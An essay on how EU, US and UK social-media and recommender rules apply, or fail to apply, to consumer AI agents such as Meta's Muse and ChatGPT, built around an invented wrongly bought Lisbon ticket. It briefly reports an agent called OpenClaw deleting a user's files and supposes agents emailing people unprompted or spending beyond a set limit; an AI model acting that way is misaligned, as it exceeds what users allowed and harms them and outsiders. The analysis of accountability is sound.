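# Governing AI agents that act for people: what the rules for social media and recommender systems leave open

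## Systems that recommend and systems that act

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks what a person sees, such as posts in a social media feed or suggested products in an online shop. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with limited step-by-step supervision. A feed might show someone a cheap flight, while an agent can look for the flight, fill in the passenger's name and pay.

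Legislators, regulators and courts have spent about two decades making rules for social media, and many of those rules concern what platforms show people and why. AI agents for ordinary consumers are much newer. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched one called Muse only in September 2026. Lawyers, regulators and companies disagree about how far the older rules apply to software that sends emails and pays bills for people. Some think existing law is enough. Others want safety requirements that products must meet in advance, a legal duty of loyalty to the user, or reliable ways to identify an AI agent and stop it.

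In law, "agent" has long meant a person who acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. AI agents are called by the same word, but it is disputed whether any of the legal consequences of agency apply to them.

### One cycle of a feed

A feed starts from signals: what the person clicked, watched, hid or lingered over, whom they follow, what similar people did. The software takes a pool of available posts and predicts how this person would respond to each one. It then has to turn the predictions into an order. Many feeds do so with some version of a weighted sum:

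score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(hide) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of a response, and each w is a weight that the platform sets. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for a click, 10 for a comment and −50 for hiding the post. A post with a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.1% chance of a hide scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. If the platform raises the comment weight to 20, the score doubles to 0.20, even though users' preferences haven't changed. Much of a platform's power over a feed comes from setting these weights, which users rarely see.

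The app displays the highest-scoring posts with some adverts among them, and the person taps, scrolls on or closes the app. The app uses that response to help choose what to show next. The feed may have changed the person's mood or opinions, but it has not spent their money or written to anyone in their name. If they want an advertised product, they still have to buy it themselves.

### One cycle of an AI agent

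In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) says that language models that write on request are like copilots, while AI agents are like autopilots. One of Kolt's examples of an agent is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It could order groceries or book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

Suppose a user gives an AI agent the goal "get me a dentist's appointment next week". The agent's language model drafts a plan to check the calendar, open the dentist's booking page and pick a slot. It then produces a tool call, a short structured instruction such as "read the calendar, Monday to Friday". The model cannot open the calendar itself, so surrounding software, called scaffolding, runs the instruction and returns the result, which shows that only Tuesday is free. The next call opens the booking page, but Tuesday is full, so the plan has to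 change. The model might try early slots on Wednesday, ask the user what to do, or, if it has access to email, ask a colleague to move a meeting. Calls and results alternate until the model treats the goal as met or the scaffolding makes it stop and ask.

Nobody told the AI agent to email the colleague. That option came up during the task, because of a result that neither the user nor the engineers had foreseen. Feeds and agents also differ in when people make choices. With a feed, a person responds at the end of every cycle, whereas an AI agent can go through dozens of cycles between human decisions, and any of them may change something in the world, even if it only adds a message to somebody's inbox.

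Not everyone separates AI agents from recommender systems. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper published on 31 March 2026 by the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments" and counts recommender systems among the possible cases. The DRCF brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, but the paper does not set policy. Its test is whether a service can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions, and a feed arguably does all three when it reorders a screen. The narrower definition, which requires planning and the use of tools, excludes recommender systems, but that choice of definition does not prove that the law should treat the two differently.

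### Degrees of autonomy

The DRCF also sets out a scale with five levels.

1. A tool does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. It has no memory and takes no action outside the conversation.
2. An assistant plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search or a calendar, and proposes what to do next. The user carries it out.
3. An operator handles a bounded job from start to finish once the user authorises it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back. Submitting an expense claim is the DRCF's example.
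4. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions.
5. An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps within a budget limit and with a kill switch.

A tool explains the fare conditions, and an assistant offers three flights. An operator buys the flight the user asked for. A collaborator finds a wedding invitation in the user's email and suggests the trip.

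In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the collaborator "mostly theoretical". Muse, released less than six months later, is already close to the DRCF's description of a collaborator. It makes suggestions that nobody asked for, keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks for approval before sensitive steps.

An AI agent's level of autonomy depends as much on its settings as on its software. The same agent is barely an assistant if it may only read email, and an operator or more if it may send email and spend money without asking. A rule that sorted products by level of autonomy would have to specify whose settings count.

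### Muse

Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, for instance to sell a car for more or to lower a bill. It remembers details that someone mentioned once. It can also turn a recipe video they saved on Instagram into a grocery list, so something a feed showed them can become the basis for a purchase.

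Meta's AI agent, Muse, had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026). It launched in the UK on 24 November, with Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet among the connected businesses (Faisal, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*, 2026). The British data protection regulator, the ICO, responded with a reminder of Meta's legal duties and a voluntary monitoring scheme (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). On 7 December Meta announced that the agent was also available in the EU (*Meet Muse*, 2026).

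Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that also holds the user's data. A separate AI agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and controls access to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for an approval step, in which Muse stops until the user agrees. Meta's examples of actions that require this step are sending an email and making a purchase.

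Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking if the user has already authorised them. A user can limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports executives as saying that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, which can undermine safety. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that somebody has to decide in advance which actions are low-risk, and that is mostly Meta.

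Meta states that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data on their virtual machine, with its ad systems. Muse carries no adverts and is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. Constantin pointed out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) that the advertising promise rests on company policy, because the system's design does not yet prevent Meta from looking at the data. Meta promised to release a confidential version by the end of 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, which would prevent this. The advertising promise also covers only advertising. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring commerce as a source of revenue, and Meta could take a commission from a shop without passing any conversations to its ad systems.

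### Who sees and controls what

The user is the person the AI agent acts for. The developer trains the underlying model, and the provider builds the AI agent and offers it to users. Meta is both developer and provider of Muse, but a small firm might build its product on a model from OpenAI or Google. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI agent in its own business. The insurer Allianz, for example, uses seven specialised AI agents to process claims for spoiled food, according to the DRCF. A site operator runs the website or service that the AI agent enters to act. Outsiders are the other people the AI agent's actions affect.

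| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| User | With Muse, the browser as it works and a record of what it has done and plans to do | Which services it connects to, whether it may read or also act, the answer at each approval step |
| Developer | User interactions, where the terms allow it to train on them (Muse's do, unless the user opts out) | How the model tends to plan and behave, across every product built on it |
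| Provider | Potentially everything on the machine, unless encryption prevents it | The tools, the default permissions, which actions need approval |
| Deployer | Its own records of the work | The tasks, the data, when a human employee steps in |
| Site operator | Visits, orders and payments on its own site | Prices, terms, whether to serve or block the visitor |
| Outsiders | Only what reaches them, such as an email | Very little |

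The site operator's position is the least clear. An order from an AI agent may look much like one from a person, and Meta does not explain in its launch post whether or how Muse identifies itself to the websites it visits. Some businesses have already taken a position on agents. Axios noted that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

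Responsibility is hard to assign when control is divided among so many parties. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which the company that makes the model, the company that makes the product and the business that deploys it are each partly accountable. When the agent acts for a consumer, that consumer also has some control, since the permissions they gave shaped what the agent could do.

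### The Lisbon flight

A user asks an AI agent for a return flight to Lisbon under £250. The agent, which has access to the user's email and a payment card, buys a non-refundable £410 ticket for the wrong week.

Ordinary mistakes could lead the AI agent to book the wrong flights. It might take the dates from an old email, written before the user and a friend moved the trip by a week. It might read £250 as the limit for each leg rather than for the whole trip, and book two legs at £205 each. Nothing would look wrong afterwards, because the airline would accept the card and send a confirmation, and the action log, the record of what the AI agent did and under whose authority, would record the steps as successful.

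An AI agent that works as Meta describes Muse should stop for approval before it pays, so the user could have caught the mistake. But if the user, tired of being asked, had given it standing permission to buy travel, they would first learn of the ticket from the receipt. Payment protections may not help much either. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Meta says Link's cover on eligible purchases includes damaged or lost items, price drops and returns, but it does not list flights booked for the wrong week.

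If the same £410 ticket appears in a feed, the user sees the price and the dates and most likely scrolls past. To lose the money, they would have to open the airline's site, choose those dates, type in a name and pay, with the total on the screen. The feed may have ranked the offer highly for bad reasons, and it may show the offer to a million other people, a few of whom will regret buying, but each of them will have made the purchase themselves.

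The law might care about the difference for several reasons. The AI agent's purchase may bind the user to a contract they never saw, and at the least it leaves them arguing for a refund from an airline that did nothing wrong. The DRCF notes that an AI agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at once, which leaves little time to object. An AI agent with access to accounts can also do damage well beyond its task. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it then deleted files from her Mac. The effects can also reach people who never chose to use an AI agent, such as the friend who gets an email with the wrong dates and books a hotel to match. Kolt asks what an AI agent has authority to do when an instruction leaves gaps, when it must go back to the user for consent, and who is liable when harm occurs. A feed seldom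 raises the first two questions, because the person who sees the offer also decides whether to take it.

There are also reasons to doubt that the difference between recommending and acting matters so much. An AI agent recommends before it acts. The agent in the Lisbon example ranked the fares first, and a user who approves the one fare it presents is doing something similar to a user who taps the first post in a feed. A feed can also do harm without spending anyone's money, since small effects on a very large number of people can add up to more harm than one bad ticket. Automatic purchases also existed before AI agents. Subscriptions renew themselves, and auction sites have long placed bids on behalf of customers. In the DRCF's view, an organisation is no less responsible for complying with the law because its system operates with some autonomy. On that reasoning, the Lisbon ticket raises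 the usual questions, such as what the provider promised and whether the product worked with reasonable care, and these still have to be answered when software made the purchase.

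## What social media and recommender rules cover

Most rules for social media and recommender systems apply only to particular kinds of service or conduct. In the EU, they usually cover a service because it stores and publishes what its users supply. In the US, much depends on who created the information that did the harm, and in the UK, on whether users can come across what others have posted. An AI agent that buys a plane ticket may do none of these things. Some of the rules will still cover some agents, especially agents built into a large platform or search engine.

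### Storing and publishing in the EU

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to "intermediary services", which carry or store information that other people provide. The legal text from the Council of the EU lists three kinds: services that transmit information, services that keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, and hosting services, which store information at a user's request. An online platform is a hosting service that "stores and disseminates information to the public", which means making it available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". Facebook does this with a public post, whereas an email provider delivers a message only to the recipients the sender chose.

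Article 2 explicitly excludes from the Act any service that is not an intermediary, even if it works through one. An AI agent that books a hotel through a large travel platform therefore does not take on the platform's duties by using it.

The Act's definition of a recommender system is also narrower than the everyday one. It covers an automated system "used by an online platform" to suggest information to users or to determine the order or prominence of what they see. The AI agent that ranked fares to Lisbon is therefore not a recommender system under the Act if its provider runs no online platform.

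Two articles on design and ranking apply to all online platforms except those run by the smallest businesses. Article 25 forbids platforms to run an interface "in a way that deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service", or that otherwise seriously impairs free and informed choice. The European Commission may issue guidelines on practices such as pop-ups that keep asking a question the user has already answered, and subscriptions that are harder to end than to start.

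The ban has a large exception for practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, calls this a loophole and hopes that it will be closed by the Digital Fairness Act, which she expected the Commission to propose in the last quarter of 2026. The other laws still apply to these practices, but a misleading offer to a consumer will often fall under consumer law rather than the ban, whether a feed or an AI agent presents it.

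Article 27 requires a platform to set out in its terms and conditions the "main parameters" of its recommender systems, including the most significant ranking criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must let users switch between them at any time, from the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

A real formula makes it easier to judge how much this reveals. Mbioh, in *Beyond Possessive Agency*, reproduces a simplified version of TikTok's, which became public through a New York Times investigation in 2021:

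score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This is a weighted sum like the one in the previous section, with V for the weights and E for the expected viewing time. If TikTok still ranked videos this way, Article 27 would require it to tell users that likes, comments and viewing time count, and why some count more than others. According to the law firm Freshfields, platforms do not have to explain how their systems weight individual parameters, so TikTok could keep the V values secret. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a statement of how it weighs price against travel time and whether a seller's commission affects its choice. The DSA does not require providers of private agents to give one.

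### Extra duties for very large services

Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have heavier duties. The Commission designates each one as a very large online platform or very large online search engine, and the company then has four months to comply.

Under Article 34, the company must assess systemic risks that stem from "the design or functioning of their service and its related systems", or from the way people use it. It must do this every year and before launching any function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article covers illegal content, elections, public security, public health, minors, and mental and physical well-being. It also covers several fundamental rights, including a high level of consumer protection, which could matter a good deal for AI agents. For example, an agent that misreads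 a price limit in the same way for a million people might pose a systemic risk, even though a single wrong purchase would not.

Article 34 also requires the company to consider "automated exploitation of the service". A very large marketplace or social network may therefore have to examine what other companies' AI agents do on its site, for instance if they post thousands of false reviews. The agents' providers have no matching duty under the article.

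Once a company has identified a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures". The company can change the service's design or terms, or test and adapt its algorithms. For an AI agent, one measure could be an approval step before any non-refundable purchase, but the company initially decides which measures to use.

Article 37 also requires companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a company that gets anything less than "positive" has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations. It may reject them if it gives reasons. The company picks its own auditor (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). However, under the Act, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm cannot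 do the job for more than ten consecutive years.

Article 38 lets users opt out of personalised ranking. Very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one option for each recommender system "which is not based on profiling", as worded in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict what they will like. Applying this rule to search engines does not quite fit the Act's own definition of a recommender system, which mentions only platforms.

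Amazon challenged both its designation under the Digital Services Act and the duty to offer recommendations without profiling, but the EU's General Court dismissed the action (*Amazon EU Sarl v Commission*, 2025). A shop that ranks other sellers' products can therefore come under the same rules as a social network. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch case, Bits of Freedom v. Meta, as the first in which a court applied the Act's recommender rules. The campaign group complained that Facebook and Instagram made the option without profiling hard to find, and switched back to the profiled feed when a user reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to find and to keep a user's choice in place.

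An AI agent without profiling is hard to picture. People give an agent access to their calendar and email so that it can take their habits into account, and an agent that ignored those habits would book worse flights. A right to make the agent forget one thing, or to see which personal detail led to a purchase, might be more useful, but Article 38 grants neither.

Finally, Article 40 gives researchers access to data from very large services. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risk, and a company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Other researchers who meet some of the same conditions, including people at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already public on the service. This second route works reasonably well for public posts, but it would yield very little about an AI agent because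 the agent's bookings and emails are not public.

### The Commission designates ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated the AI assistant ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave it until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under this part of the Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. There were then 28 designated services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

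The Commission based its decision on ChatGPT's search function. The Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these users are only part of ChatGPT's audience, since many conversations don't use the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from the other functions.

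Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure, because they see a case that the chat function is one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess under Article 34. They add that even without this argument, the assessment must cover how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources.

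The same argument could be made about actions. In 2025, OpenAI added the abilities of its web-browsing agent, Operator, to ChatGPT, so one product can now search for a flight and book it. If chat is a related system, booking might be one too, particularly when it starts from a search. But the argument gets weaker the less a task involves searching. A user who tells ChatGPT to cancel a gym membership isn't searching for anything, even if the agent has to look up the gym's address.

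Stan also suggests that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Article 6 protects hosting services from liability for material they store at a user's request, as long as they do not know it is illegal, or remove it quickly once they do. But the protection is for information "provided by a recipient of the service", so even if ChatGPT were a platform, it would not easily cover sentences that the model wrote or a payment that the agent made.

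### Private agents and built-in agents

An AI agent that a company sells as a separate app might read the user's email, compare fares and pay. It publishes nothing, so it isn't an online platform, and Articles 25 and 27 do not apply. Without a designation, Articles 34 to 40 do not apply either.

An agent might still count as a hosting service if it keeps the user's files on the provider's computers. Muse may qualify, because it gives every user a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The provider would then have some basic duties, such as offering a contact point that does "not solely rely on automated tools". A user with the wrong ticket would have somebody to write to, but the Act would not oblige that person to do anything about the ticket.

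An agent that searches the web could come closer to the definition of a search engine, but its users would be hard to count. The Act counts a person as an active user of a search engine if they have submitted a query and seen indexed information on its interface. Someone who tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight" may see only the confirmation, while the agent runs forty searches in the background. It is unclear whether that person counts towards the threshold of 45 million users. If not, an agent could have far more users than that and still fall below the threshold, because it shows them so little of what it finds.

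The Act could cover an agent that is part of a service the Commission has already designated. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models could come under the Act "if they were integrated into another service already designated". A Commission source told the news agency that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X.

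Muse's links to WhatsApp and Instagram will test how far this goes. The Commission has designated both services, but it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, its feature for broadcasting to large audiences, not because of private messages. Meta could argue that Muse is a separate private service that people reach through WhatsApp. The Commission could reply that an agent that turns Instagram videos into shopping lists is a related system of Instagram. If the Commission is right, Meta may have had to assess the risks before it launched Muse in the EU. The text supports either reading, and I do not expect the question to be settled without a decision from the Commission or a court.

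Even a favourable answer would give users only limited protection. Article 34 requires a company to study risks across society, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. Under Recital 121, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, users should get compensation for damage that a provider causes by breaching its duties under the Act, but those duties don't include buying the right ticket.

### Section 230 and information from someone else

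American law starts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Courts usually apply this protection when three conditions are met: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from someone else. If a stranger posts a lie about you on Facebook, all three hold for Meta, so you can sue the stranger but generally not the company.

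The provider of an AI agent that buys the wrong ticket probably meets the first condition, since it runs an online service, but it would have trouble meeting the other two. The user would complain that the agent spent money carelessly or without permission, which has little to do with publishing. And if an order form counts as information, the agent supplied at least part of the harmful information by filling in the dates. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a provider whose software composed the order would struggle to show that it came from someone else.

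Some cases fall in between. If an airline advertises a false price and the agent repeats it word for word, the information comes from the airline, and the provider has a better argument that Section 230 protects it. The same may be true if a user dictates an insulting email and the agent sends it unchanged. The argument weakens if the user writes "tell him what I think of him" and the agent chooses the insults. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 oral argument in Gonzalez v. Google that AI-generated material goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content and so lacks protection, but the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

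Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar the claim. Another federal appeals court took the opposite approach in M.P. v. Meta (2025), treating Facebook's ranking of posts as part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects. The limits of Section 230 therefore do not exactly match the distinction between recommending and acting, though an agent's own purchase is much harder to bring within the protection than a ranked post.

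### Ranking as speech

The Philadelphia court relied partly on Moody v. NetChoice, a Supreme Court decision from July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and trade associations challenged them under the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

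This makes some feed rules difficult to impose in the US. A state that ordered Facebook to rank political posts neutrally would probably be regulating speech. The Court did not decide whether a feed is protected as speech when its algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether the same protection applies when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

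The functions that the lower courts had not considered may matter more for AI agents. Kagan mentioned payments on Venmo and running a ride service like Uber, and doubted that the analysis would be the same for all such functions. Buying a ticket is more like these than like editing a newspaper. A law that required an approval step before a payment would mainly regulate conduct, but a provider could raise a serious constitutional objection to a law that set which airline an agent must list first, because such a list is much closer to the feed in Moody.

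### The lawsuits over addictive design

Families, school districts and states in the US have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over how platforms work rather than what people post on them. They blame features such as endless feeds, autoplay and constant notifications for addiction, depression and self-harm among young people. The two main groups of cases are in a federal court in Oakland and a California state court in Los Angeles.

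In November 2023, the federal judge examined each feature separately. Claims over weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete could go ahead, because a company could fix these without changing what it publishes. Section 230 barred some other claims, including those over endless feeds. The line between the two groups is not obvious, and the state court in Los Angeles ruled more favorably for the plaintiffs.

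The first trials produced verdicts in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties in the state's child safety case. Meta and Google said they would appeal. The verdicts do not bind the courts hearing the thousands of other claims, and the companies could still win their appeals on Section 230 grounds.

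These cases may be the most useful part of American social media law for a user of an AI agent. The user could argue that the agent was defectively designed because it allowed large, non-refundable purchases by default. That claim would not depend on anyone's published words. But the plaintiff in Los Angeles alleged injury to her health, while the Lisbon user lost only £410. American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss under product liability or negligence, and tend to leave such losses to contract law.

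### The UK Online Safety Act

According to Mbioh, the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 and the DSA both focus on content that platforms amplify and curate. The British Act covers search services and user-to-user services, where one user may "encounter" content that another has posted or generated. It also has rules for sites that publish pornography. The companies must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and have additional duties to protect children.

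The UK regulator Ofcom explained how the Online Safety Act applies to AI in an open letter in November 2024. A site where people create chatbots and share them with others can be a user-to-user service. A generative AI tool that searches more than one website or database can be a search service. An AI companion that talks to one person, draws on no outside sources and shares nothing with other users may fall outside both categories.

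This gap attracted attention in January 2026, when Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate X, where users posted such images, but had less power over standalone chatbots. In February the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. The change would help with images of abuse or instructions for suicide. But an unwanted ticket from a real airline is not illegal content, and the Act's definition of illegal content excludes offences under the main unfair trading rules.

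One provision of the Act seems to fit AI agents well. A bot can count as a user of a service if it interacts with other users' content and the service's provider does not control it. If someone's agent posts a threat on a forum, the forum must treat the post as it would one from a person. Services whose only user content is email are exempt, so if the agent sends the same threat through one of them, the provider has no such duty, though the threat may still be a crime.

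### The Lisbon flight, shown and bought

The table applies each rule to the £410 ticket as if the events had happened in the country concerned. The assumptions are that the feed belongs to a very large platform, the airline wrote the offer, and the AI agent is a separate, private service that buys from the airline's own website.

| Rule | A feed shows the offer | An AI agent buys the ticket |
|---|---|---|
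| DSA, Article 25 | Bans a manipulative display, unless consumer or data protection law covers it | Does not apply to the agent or to the airline's site |
| DSA, Article 27 | The platform must explain its main ranking criteria | The provider need not explain why the agent chose this fare |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The platform must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to consumers | Apply only if the agent is part of a designated service or a related system, and then to patterns of error |
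| DSA, Article 37 | An auditor checks the platform every year | Same condition as Articles 34 and 35 |
| DSA, Article 38 | The user can choose a feed without profiling | No useful equivalent |
| DSA, Article 40 | Researchers can request data on systemic risks | Same condition, and bookings are not public |
| Section 230 | Probably protects the platform, though courts disagree about recommendations | Probably does not protect the provider, since the agent filled in the order |
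| Moody v. NetChoice | The platform's ranking may be protected speech | The list of fares may be speech, but the payment hardly is |
| Addictive-design cases | A claim needs injury from the design, which one offer is unlikely to cause | A claim of defective design is possible, but financial loss alone is a weak basis |
| Online Safety Act | Duties apply if the offer is illegal content, such as a fraud | Search duties may apply to the results the agent finds, but not to the purchase |

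The rules in the left-hand column are far from complete protection. All of them allow a lawful but overpriced ticket to stay at the top of a feed. Most of the rules in the right-hand column do not apply to the agent, or apply only if it is part of something else. Section 230 is a partial exception because its absence helps the user by leaving the provider open to a lawsuit, though the user would still need another law to sue under.

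The rules in the table don't settle what the agent had authority to do, a question that rarely comes up with a feed. For example, if a user gives an agent standing permission to "buy travel" and then sets a £250 limit in a particular message, the rules don't settle whether the agent may exceed that limit, or whether the airline may rely on the purchase either way.

The rules do just as little about mistaken transactions. The closest provision is Article 32 of the DSA, which requires an online marketplace that learns of an illegal product to inform people who bought it in the previous six months. But a flight booked by mistake is a legal product that is wrong only for that user in that week, and the airline has no way to know this.

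The rules also leave a gap when an agent harms someone who doesn't use it. The friend who booked a hotel for the wrong dates never signed up with the agent's provider, so settings and explanations for users don't help. Content rules sometimes protect outsiders, such as when someone asks a platform to remove a defamatory post about them. But they don't help the friend, because a polite email with the wrong dates contains nothing that anyone would want removed.

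If a platform wrongly deletes a user's post, the user can complain under Article 20 of the DSA, and the platform must restore the post if the complaint is justified. It can do this because the post is on its own servers. An AI agent's provider cannot retrieve the £410 already paid to the airline or unsend the email to the friend. The airline could cancel the ticket, but it sold the seat at the advertised price, and none of these laws requires it to do so.

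## The view that existing law is enough

Some lawyers and officials think AI agents need few or no new rules, because older, more general law already covers them. People have long acted through employees, brokers and machines, and courts have long had to decide who pays when one makes a mistake. Courts usually hold whoever put the employee or machine to work responsible for what it does in the course of that work.

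People have been making contracts through machines for decades. In Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking (1971), a motorist had taken a ticket from an automatic machine at the entrance to a London car park. The English Court of Appeal held that he had a contract with the owner, although he had dealt only with a machine, and that the owner could not rely on conditions the motorist had no fair chance to read beforehand. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

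In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) compare the Air Canada case to one in which an AI agent sells a firm's product at half price by mistake. They also mention an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices that their own AI tools had quoted to customers.

One advantage of this approach is that it works from the day a product launches, because no parliament has to define "AI agent" first. It also gives the injured person a defendant who has money and who can't avoid liability by showing that nobody understands why the software did what it did.

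But if Air Canada is responsible for its chatbot, then by the same principle the user in the Lisbon example may be responsible to the airline for their personal AI agent. Whether existing law is enough for that user depends on whether they owe the airline £410 and, if so, whether they can get it back from the provider.

### Authority, and an agent that is not a person

Legal agency requires both the principal and the agent to consent, according to the definition Kolt quotes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that courts often follow. When a human agent makes a contract with the authority to do so, the contract binds the principal as though the principal had signed it.

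Actual authority comes from the principal's words and conduct, as the human agent reasonably understands them. Suppose the Lisbon user had employed a human assistant with standing permission to buy travel. The message setting a £250 limit would narrow that permission for this trip, so the assistant would have no actual authority to pay £410. Whether the assistant had authority to book the wrong week is less clear. If the only dates in the user's email were the old ones, the assistant could reasonably have believed that the user wanted them, and a ticket for that week costing £250 or less might have been authorised even though it was useless.

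Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see an agent's private instructions. It binds the principal when something the principal did leads the other party to reasonably believe that the human agent has authority. A supplier that has filled a shop manager's orders for years can rely on the next one, even if the owner secretly cut the manager's budget the day before. The airline didn't know about the £250 limit either, but it may not have known that an agent was involved at all, since an order with the user's name and card looks like an order from the user. If so, it had no belief about an agent's authority, and the doctrine doesn't fit the case very well.

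A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, knowing the important facts. A user who takes the £410 flight has clearly accepted the purchase. A user who asks the airline to move the ticket to the right week might also ratify the purchase, because the request treats the booking as the user's own.

The main obstacle to applying any of this directly is that an AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot agree to act for anyone, and a court cannot order it to pay. When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal isn't bound, the other party can usually claim from the agent, but no one can claim from software. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, treats it as an open question whether AI agents are "agents" in the legal sense.

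A court could avoid the problem by treating the AI agent as a tool. The Restatement's commentary already treats computer programs this way, even when they malfunction in ways their users did not foresee. The order would then be the user's own act, much like an order typed on a faulty keyboard. The user would owe the airline £410, and the price limit would matter only in a dispute with the provider.

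Alternatively, a court could treat the provider as the user's legal agent. Meta is a legal person and can promise to follow instructions, so if it acted for the user through Muse and spent more than the user allowed, it would owe the user compensation. As an agent, Meta would normally also owe the user a duty of loyalty, which gives providers a good reason to deny in their terms that they are the user's agent.

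### Contracts that nobody read

American contract law has had a rule for software "agents" since 1999. Every state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. A purchase that Muse makes under a standing permission fits this definition well. If the user approved the fare on screen, a person reviewed the purchase, and the ordinary rules of contract are enough.

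Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. So neither the user nor the airline can cancel the ticket just because no human saw the order. But the section doesn't settle whether an order counts as the user's when the software has gone against an instruction. Another part of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which again raises the question of whether the AI agent is simply a tool.

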